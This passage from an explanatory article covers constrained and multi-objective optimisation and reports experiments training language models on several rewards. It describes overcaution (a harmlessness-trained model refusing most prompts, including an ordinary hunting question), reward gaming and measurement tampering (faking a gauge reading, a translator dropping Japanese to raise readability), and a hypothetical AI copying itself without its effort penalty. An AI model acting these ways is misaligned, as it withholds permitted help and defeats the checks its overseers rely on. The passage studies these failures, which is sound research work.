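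Designers who care about shares can set the floor as a percentage of the best feasible score. A floor of 30 per cent would require y to be at least 3 on the larger disc. Designers would then need a reliable estimate of the best feasible score and have to update it whenever the options changed.

### In every outcome or on average?

Suppose the optimiser chooses among A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10), maximising the first objective with a floor of 4 on the second. If the floor applies to every outcome, only B and C qualify, and the optimiser picks B.

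If the floor applies only on average, a lottery between A and C beats B on the first objective. When the optimiser picks A with probability q and C otherwise, the second objective averages 10(1 − q), which is at least 4 as long as q is no more than 0.6. The best choice is therefore 60 per cent A and 40 per cent C, which averages (6, 4), although the second objective is zero 60 per cent of the time.

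Adjusting the multiplier leads to the same mixture. An optimiser that maximises x + λy picks A when λ is below 1 and C when λ is above 1, and it never picks B. Each choice of A leaves the second objective 4 below the floor and raises λ by four steps. Each choice of C leaves it 6 above the floor and lowers λ by six steps. These changes balance when the optimiser picks A three times for every two times it picks C.

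Designers can also limit how often the outcome falls below the floor. If they allow outcomes below the floor 10 per cent of the time, the best lottery picks A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent of the time, which averages (4.6, 3.6).

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a way to enforce a limit in every case. The system tracks how much of the limit it has used, and any sequence of actions that exceeds the limit incurs an infinite penalty, so the best policy gives such sequences zero probability. This doesn't help if some risk is unavoidable. If every way of running a dam has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the farms without water, every policy has an infinitely bad expected score, and the optimiser has no basis for preferring the safer ones.

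The same choice arises in training language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found that under an average constraint, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe late in training. However, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that enforcing safety on every sample makes the optimisation brittle.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

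Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*. The system moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the chances of reaching each possible next state. Eitan Altman wrote the basic reference on the constrained version, in which the system has several reward functions and solves

maximise V₀(π), subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ fᵢ for i = 1, …, n

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected total of reward i under the policy π. The floors therefore apply to averages.

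A two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why the best policy may have to randomise. The system starts in the left state 80 per cent of the time and in the right state otherwise, and only its first action counts. In the right state it earns 1 on both objectives. In the left state it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main objective and loses 1 on the other. The second objective must average at least 0. Always moving gives it an average of −0.6, which violates the constraint. Always staying satisfies the constraint but earns only 0.2 on the main objective. If the system moves in a quarter of the cases where it starts on the left, it earns 0.4 on the main objective and the second averages exactly 0.

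Altman's book also shows that with n floors, there is a best policy that randomises in at most n states. The reason is similar to the earlier count of boundaries at a vertex. We can describe a policy by how often each combination of state and action occurs. With k states, these frequencies must satisfy k equations, one for each state, and the floors add n more conditions. At a vertex, the number of frequencies above zero is at most the number of conditions, k + n. If the system visits every state, each state needs at least one action, which leaves at most n extra actions to randomise over.

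So a system with a million states and one floor has to randomise in only one state, though that may be the state that matters most. The menu problem has a single state, and the random choice there determines which objective gets nothing.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same limit for long-run averages and shows that, with a single constraint, the system can do equally well without randomness by alternating between options. From the menu, it could choose A three times and C twice in every five rounds. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also removes the need for randomness, by requiring the constraint to hold from every situation the system might reach. Each action in a random mixture must then be acceptable by itself, so the system can take the best one.

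These results also bear on whether a vector of rewards can be reduced to a single reward. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is best, but in the two-state example every deterministic policy is worse than the randomised one. The shadow price there is 1, which makes staying and moving equally good, so a learner that maximised the weighted sum would have no reason to move exactly a quarter of the time. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give another example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy. They solve this by letting the system's actions depend on the current values of the multipliers, which keep changing as it runs.

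### What a floor leaves open

A floor on one objective does not protect another objective that nobody listed. Suppose a third objective z competes for the same resources, so that the feasible set is x² + y² + z² ≤ 1. An optimiser that maximises x with a floor of 0.3 on y chooses (0.954, 0.3, 0). Omitting z has the same effect here as omitting an attribute from a weighted sum.

A floor can also fail because it applies to a measurement. Suppose the reservoir's operators check the farms' water supply with a gauge, and the optimiser can raise the reading without delivering any water, which uses 0.1 units of power for each unit of false reading. On the quarter disc, it delivers real water only until it would have to give up more than 0.1 units of power for the next unit. That happens at y ≈ 0.1, so it fakes the other 0.2 to make the gauge read 0.3. It ends up with 0.975 units of power, instead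 of the 0.954 it would have if all the water were real.

The shadow price therefore also measures the incentive to tamper. On the disc of radius 10, each extra unit of real water at the floor takes only 0.03 units of power, so faking the reading isn't worthwhile. On the quarter ellipse with a shadow price of 31, the optimiser would give up as many as 31 units of power for each unit of false reading. Growth that makes a floor easier to meet reduces the pressure on the measurement, while growth that benefits only the main objective increases it. Even without tampering, a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that penalties don't solve this problem either.

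Some sets of floors are impossible to meet. On the quarter disc, no point scores 0.8 on both objectives. If a hundred objectives share one budget, floors at 1 per cent of each objective's best score use up the whole budget, and floors at 2 per cent are impossible to meet. An adjustable multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution meets its constraint. Designers then need another rule, such as ranking the floors or minimising the largest shortfall. With two floors of 0.8 on the quarter disc, ranking gives (0.8, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.8), depending on which comes first, and minimising the largest shortfall gives about (0.71, 0.71). Smith and colleagues note that a cautious agent with many objectives might never act at all, and suggest that this could be a good time for it to ask people what to do.

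Even finding out whether any policy can meet all the floors at once can be hard. When policies may randomise and all the rewards use the same discount rate, this is a linear programming problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that the problem is NP-hard when policies must be deterministic, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

Somebody also has to choose the floors, and Emmerich and Deutz note that choosing a sensible range can be difficult without already knowing where the front is. A floor of 0.3 is easy to meet if y can reach 1 but impossible if y can reach only 0.2. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) reviews methods in which people state the levels they want, see what is achievable and revise their requests. These methods help people learn about the problem and their own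 preferences, but they don't settle whose preferences count when the farmers want a floor of 5 and the power company wants a floor of 2.

Levels are at least easier to discuss than exchange rates. Farmers may know how much water their crops need without knowing how much electricity a unit of water is worth. Ramirez and colleagues add that people can check and contest a stated level. If engineers lower a floor, anyone can see that they have relaxed the requirement, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. The researchers still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for proxies without a clear threshold.

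Anthropic gives similar reasons for including a few "hard constraints" in the constitution that guides its AI model, Claude. Such rules can make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but they can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. Claude's hard constraints forbid actions rather than set minimum levels for outcomes. An agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once if doing nothing is always permitted, but floors on several outcomes can be impossible to meet together.

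### Thresholds and maximin

Designers can also build the idea of "enough" into the scores. With a *threshold* T, an objective counts only up to T:

score = the smaller of y and T

On the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), suppose the objectives have equal weights and values above a threshold of 6 don't count. The ends then total 6, while every point between (4, 6) and (6, 4) totals 10. The thresholds therefore keep the optimiser away from both corners, even though the front is straight. But if both thresholds were 20, they would have no effect, and the ends would tie with the middle again.

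With a sharp threshold, gains count until the threshold is reached and then stop counting. Smith and colleagues tested a more gradual alternative on BreakableBottles, a toy problem for AI designed to avoid side effects. An agent that traded off safety and performance cautiously but flexibly solved the problem faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before maximising performance. They report that the flexible agent also did better on the safety objective in some circumstances.

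*Maximin* maximises the lowest score, so it needs no thresholds. It picks B on the menu and (5, 5) on the line. Any gain in the lowest score outweighs any loss in the others, so maximin ranks (3, 3) above (2.9, 1,000). If one score is 1 in every option, maximin ranks (1, 5, 5) and (1, 9, 9) equally, though comparing the next-lowest scores would break the tie.

Stronger search can make maximin lopsided too. On the quarter ellipse where x can reach 1,000 and y only 10, maximin selects about (10, 10). The scores are equal, but x is at 1 per cent of its maximum while y is almost at its maximum. If the designers normalise the scores first, it selects about (707, 7.1).

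### When too much is also bad

Under all these rules, a higher score is never worse. Roland Pihlakas, one of Smith's co-authors, argues that many human needs are different. They are *homeostatic*, like body temperature, which has to stay within a range. Too much food or heat is harmful in itself, as well as taking resources away from other needs. He proposes giving AI systems several objectives of this kind and penalising the squared distance from each target:

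loss = (y₁ − T₁)² + (y₂ − T₂)² + … + (yₘ − Tₘ)²

Squaring the shortfalls penalises one large miss more than several small ones with the same total. On the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), with targets of 7 and 7, the point (5, 5) has a loss of 8 and (7, 3) has a loss of 16. The optimiser therefore spreads the shortfall evenly.

When the score is closeness to a target, more resources help to reduce the conflict between objectives. If the target is (7, 7), an optimiser on a quarter disc of radius 10 can reach it exactly, and it stays there however large the disc becomes. That point is the best on both objectives, so there is no longer any trade-off between them. If more were always better, (7.05, 7.05) would dominate it.

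If a strong optimiser has brought the loss to zero and the loss is certain to stay there, further action cannot lower it. Ordinary and bizarre ways of meeting the targets all have the same loss, so the loss does not favour the ordinary ones. If chance can disturb the outcome, the expected loss includes the variance, as in the earlier factory example, so the optimiser can keep lowering the expected loss by reducing the variance after the average is on target.

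Other objectives can limit this effort. Suppose that effort e reduces the variance to 1/e but pushes energy use above its own target by 0.1e. The optimiser minimises

1/e + (0.1e)²

and stops at e ≈ 3.7. Now suppose a better technique reduces the excess energy use to 0.001e. The best effort rises to about 79, although energy use ends up closer to its target than before. If the effort also has a side effect that nobody listed, and this grows in proportion to e, it becomes more than 20 times as large.

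Giving the agent a dislike of effort may not help either. One critic of Pihlakas's proposal imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every action slightly unpleasant. The AI wouldn't itself build a fortress around the bin, but it might copy its own code, remove the dislike of effort from the copy and let the copy do the work. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said homeostasis was necessary for safety but not sufficient. He replied that an agent with several objectives would also have to count the harm its copy did to its other objectives, and that building walls has diminishing returns. Both replies rely on the agent's objectives covering whatever the copy might damage.

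## What happens when AI models are trained on several rewards?

In most published experiments, a model trained on several rewards ends at a compromise between them. The main exceptions occur when one reward's scores vary much more than the others' or are much easier to raise. The model can then optimise almost entirely for that reward, even when the weights are equal.

### Weighted rewards and the drift penalty

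Developers often adapt a language model to people's preferences by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score replies, and the language model learns to write replies that score highly. With several objectives, each has its own reward model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, give the usual quantity to maximise:

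average of (w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that π writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from π₀. β sets the size of the penalty.

The best policy under this formula is the Boltzmann optimiser described earlier, applied to the weighted score with k = 1/β. A large β therefore means a weak search.

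Suppose the starting model answers a risky question half the time and refuses half the time. A full answer scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal scores (0, 1), and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The front is straight, so without a penalty the model would always answer. With β = 1 it answers 55 per cent of the time, with β = 0.1 it answers 88 per cent, and with β = 0.01 it refuses about once in 500 million tries. The penalty therefore produces a compromise on average, although each reply is still either a full answer or a refusal.

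The penalty also limits how far training can raise the probability of unusual replies. Suppose the starting model writes a certain reply one time in a million, and that reply scores 1 while all others score 0. Training raises the reply's probability to only about 2 per cent with β = 0.1, but to 99.8 per cent with β = 0.05.

### Two earlier findings

Before most of the work on language models, researchers met the same problem in *multi-task learning*, where one network learns several tasks at once. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 small linear networks to predict the torques of three robot arms, each with different random weights on the three errors. The three tasks had to share a single hidden unit. The results clustered near the vertices of the front and along parts of its edges, where the network does well on one or two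 tasks, and a large area in the centre stayed empty.

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) searches at each step for a change that improves every task at once, and stops when there is none. On this problem, it reached the balanced centre. The feasible set here consists of several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where two of them meet, so no weighted sum selects it.

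In a network with one hidden unit, and under some technical assumptions, weighted sums can reach the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' targets can be flipped so that no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated. If coin tosses decided the signs of the correlations, three tasks would meet this condition half the time and ten tasks about once in 69 billion times. The conflict comes from the network's limited capacity. Hu and colleagues note that a network with at least as many hidden units as tasks can do its best on all of them, so the front shrinks to a single point. They also acknowledge that other researchers had found well-tuned weighted sums to be as good as the specialised methods in practice.

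A reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers measure the consequences by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller proxies on its preferences. Training against a proxy almost always raises the proxy's score, but past some point the gold score stops rising with it. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards made of several parts and used constraints to keep each part's score from passing the point where it stopped tracking quality.

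*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a single learned reward. The researchers first trained without a drift penalty to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaked, then trained a model to reach that score with as little drift as possible. The multiplier on the reward could range from −1 to 1, and a negative value penalised the model for overshooting. This makes the reward a target, as in Pihlakas's homeostatic objectives, but finding the target requires the gold scores that the proxy was supposed to replace.

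### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers have since tested many methods for handling the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that include many requests for dangerous help. The table shows the average scores from the two reward models and the share of replies that the harmlessness model accepts.

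| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

Each model trained on a single reward ended at an extreme. The one trained only on the harmlessness reward refused to answer most prompts. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, reached a clear compromise. Its helpfulness score was about 88 per cent of the way from the worst in the table to the best, and its harmlessness score was 79 per cent of the way.

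These figures also suggest that the front bulges far outward. Choosing between the two single-reward models by coin toss would average only (1.2, 0.6), which is worse on both rewards than the model they started from. GAPO's result would have a higher weighted sum than either single-reward model for any weight on helpfulness between about 0.26 and 0.91. A compromise was therefore available here without a special method, as long as the weights weren't very lopsided.

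GAPO modifies MGDA, which makes all the objectives improve at the same rate. That is inefficient when one objective is nearly as good as it can get and another has far to go. An objective's gradient is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and the gradient's length is how fast it rises. Suppose two objectives have perpendicular gradients, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA's step raises both objectives equally. GAPO divides each gradient by its length first, so its step raises the second objective three times as much as the first.

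Both methods stop when no small change would improve every objective. This is true at every Pareto-optimal point, including the corners, so neither method has a criterion for selecting among them. If the model that refuses most prompts was already on the front, either method would have left it unchanged had training started from it. The compromise in the table therefore depends partly on starting from a fairly balanced model.

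Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness under a cap on average harm. It more than doubled the helpfulness score but left harmlessness close to its starting level, because the method gives no reward for reducing average harm below the cap.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a more exact example of this effect. Its model was trained to choose between two candidate replies to each prompt, maximising safety with a floor of −0.6473 on average helpfulness. Training on 74,000 examples raised helpfulness from −0.887 to −0.6479, almost exactly at the floor, and safety from −1.90 to −1.60. On new examples, helpfulness was slightly above the floor, at −0.629.

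Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, built on the same idea with a method called MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes variants of Safe RLHF that replace the cap on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of harm.

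### Training on conflicting preferences

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of replies. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one, measured against the starting model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, applied this to summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60 per cent of their 92,858 pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one, so the two objectives conflicted.

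We can work out what a weighted sum of DPO losses does with such a pair. Let p be the probability, according to the model in training, that the better summary wins, and let w be the weight on quality. The loss is

−w·log(p) − (1 − w)·log(1 − p)

and it is smallest at p = w. Training starts at p = 0.5. If the weight on quality is 0.8 and the model can fit the pair freely, p rises to 0.8 and the figure for conciseness falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The logarithms prevent a corner, just as they did when the reservoir's operators divided the water in proportion to the weights.

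The experiments were consistent with this. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, two methods based on weighted losses generally improved the objective with the higher weight and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, improved both. It starts from the weighted gradient and adjusts it, within a limited radius, to help the objective that would otherwise improve least. It also caps the adjustment according to the weights, because the uncapped version moved too far towards the objective with the lower weight.

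Success on a pair is measured, for each objective, by a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the model comes to favour that objective's winner. When the objectives disagree about a pair, the two numbers add up to 1, so RACO could only have improved both averages by doing better on pairs where the objectives agree. If 60 per cent of the pairs conflict, the best attainable averages lie on a straight line from (1, 0.4) to (0.4, 1), so the losing objective still averages 0.4 at either end.

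RACO may not lead to a different trade-off in the long run. Chen and colleagues proved that any point where it settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that no small change would lower that loss to first order. Its advantage must then come from the route it takes, which stationary point it reaches, or where it is when training stops.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes a more cautious method, PAMA, which measures how much better than expected an action was for each objective. If the action was better for all of them, PAMA reinforces it according to the smallest improvement. If it was better for some and worse for others, PAMA doesn't reinforce it. He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. Over eight trials, PAMA did better on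 both rewards than a fixed weighted sum, which balanced them poorly. MGDA showed no advantage over the weighted sum.

### When the most variable reward takes over

The clearest cases of neglect come from *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular training method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies and adds up the rewards of each. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

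advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that this favours whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σₘ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage almost ignores the first reward. A reward that is the same for every reply in a group has no influence at all, whatever its weight.

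They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to those of the starting model.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the starting model |
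|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example it answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, so that uncorrelated rewards have equal influence. It raised both scores slightly. GRPO did less damage to Sarashina, a Japanese model, which also lost accuracy. In 66 per cent of comparisons, the judge still preferred Sarashina's translations after training to those of the starting model.

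Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalised each reward separately, and found an even more extreme case of neglect. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, rewarding correctness on a scale from −3 to 3 and format with 0 or 1. Before training, 4.7 per cent of its replies had the correct format. GRPO raised this to 76 per cent and GDPO to 81 per cent. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the group's standard deviation ended at 0 per cent, although it was almost as accurate as ordinary GRPO. Dividing gives more influence to groups whose replies earn similar rewards, which may be how the format reward affects training.

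Separate normalisation has its own risks because it can magnify small differences between replies. If one reply in a group of 16 breaks a safety rule, its normalised safety score is nearly 4 standard deviations below average, however small the original penalty was. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI caregivers for people with dementia, points out that this keeps rare safety violations from being lost among larger rewards. But it also magnifies random errors when the replies are almost equally good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved results when a learned reward model gave noisy scores, but made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact.

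### When one reward is easier than the rest

Even after normalisation, training may favour the reward that is easiest to raise. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within the limit. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 training steps, and correctness fell at first.

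Before training with GDPO, a larger model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.4 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, and exceeded the length limit on 85.6 per cent. GDPO reduced overlong answers to 0.2 per cent and accuracy to 53.1 per cent. This is still a compromise, since accuracy fell only slightly, but changing the weights had little effect on it. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A Pareto front with flat sides would behave similarly.

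Liu and colleagues did better by changing the reward so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Answer | Simple sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple sum, a short wrong answer earned the same total reward as a long correct one. With the new reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7 per cent, higher than before training, and 12.3 per cent of its answers were too long.

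Image generators have the same problem. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on four rewards. ICT and CLIP measure how well an image matches the prompt, and HP and HPS predict how much people will like it. The table shows how often the trained model outscored the original on each reward, so 50 per cent means no overall change.

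| Training | ICT | CLIP | HP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward alone | 57% | 53% | 90% | 88% |
| Equal weights | 51% | 47% | 52% | 83% |
| Weights of 4, 1, 4 and 1 | 52% | 44% | 57% | 80% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 56% | 44% | 85% | 62% |

With equal weights, HPS improved nearly as much as it did when it was the only reward, while HP hardly improved at all. Giving HP four times the weight of HPS made little difference. The results for ICT and CLIP are weaker evidence, because those scores rose little even when the model was trained on them alone.

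Scale may explain part of the difference. Training on HPS alone raised the average HPS score by about 0.014, while training on HP alone raised it by only 0.002. Ba and colleagues blame the use of one target for all prompts, because the highest score that a good image can reach varies from prompt to prompt. But in the loss they describe, the target is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Training keeps pushing for a higher score even after an image is as good as its prompt allows, and the remaining ways to raise the score may make the image worse.

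Their own method gives each prompt a separate target, made from the undominated images in a sample of 50. It also uses a language model that can process images to detect when a reward has started to do damage, and then removes that reward. Only ICT and HP remained at the end. The share of images that improved on all four rewards rose from 13 per cent under equal weights to 17 per cent, and human judges preferred the method's images to the original model's 76 per cent of the time. But the gains were still uneven, with HP now improving the most instead of HPS.

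### One model for every preference

Other researchers train a single model to follow whatever weights the user assigns to the rewards. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the weights in the prompt, for example by asking for a reply that is 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. When most of the training used nearly equal weights, the model covered the front between harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its front between humour and helpfulness collapsed. More training with lopsided weights restored it.

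The MAESTRO method keeps shifting training towards the reward weightings on which the model currently does worst. With LLaMA-2-7B, it took about 9 hours on one processor, compared with 102 hours to train eleven separate models for different weightings. Its Pareto front was at least as good as theirs.

In this work, covering the Pareto front means reaching its ends as well as its middle, and the user chooses a point on it by setting the weights. Lee and colleagues asked the trained model which animals one could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals. With equal weights, it listed them and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, although the question is fairly ordinary.

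### Keeping several quantities in balance

The experiments so far measured single replies or images. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether existing language models could keep several quantities in balance over many steps. They did not train the models on these tasks. Each model received simple text descriptions of its situation and repeatedly chose actions. In some tasks, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target, and in others it had to balance objectives for which more was always better.

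Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta examined whether the runaway optimisation that people fear from reinforcement learning also occurs in language models, and they report that it clearly does. Models that had been handling several limited objectives could start maximising a single one without limit. The failures began at different times in different runs, but the models usually behaved similarly afterwards.

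The shape of the Pareto front can't explain this kind of failure, since the models had already been following a balanced course of action. Optimisation may not be the cause either, because a language model predicts how a text continues, and a long record of repeated actions can make another repetition more likely. Whatever the cause, a model that balances its objectives in single replies won't necessarily do so over a long task.

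### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments had two objectives, and none of those with detailed results above had more than four, so they are weak evidence about long lists of objectives. The researchers trained language models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems have. Search was also limited, since Liu and colleagues compared 4 or 16 replies to each prompt and the experiment with a floor on helpfulness compared only two. Many of the methods also penalised drift from a starting model that was already reasonably balanced.

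Short Pareto fronts make compromises look safer than they might be elsewhere. On the Reddit summaries, even the neglected objective could still score 0.4 out of 1. In Lee and colleagues' work on summaries, the two reward models scored replies almost independently, so there was little trade-off to find.

In most of the studies, models also did the scoring, and their scores can be unreliable. The translation that contained no Japanese still scored 0.57 for accuracy, not far below the 0.69 for a real translation of the same sentence. Lee and colleagues checked their results with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but one rival that had done well under the original reward models did very badly. The mathematics and coding rewards are more reliable, because they check answers directly or run the code.

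How much the rewards conflict also depends on the length of training. Ba and colleagues trained their image generator on CLIP alone. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4 per cent and the two measures of human preference, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1 per cent, so there was almost no conflict. After 400 steps, CLIP was up by 7.3 per cent, but HPS was down by 2.8 per cent and HP by 4.4 per cent.
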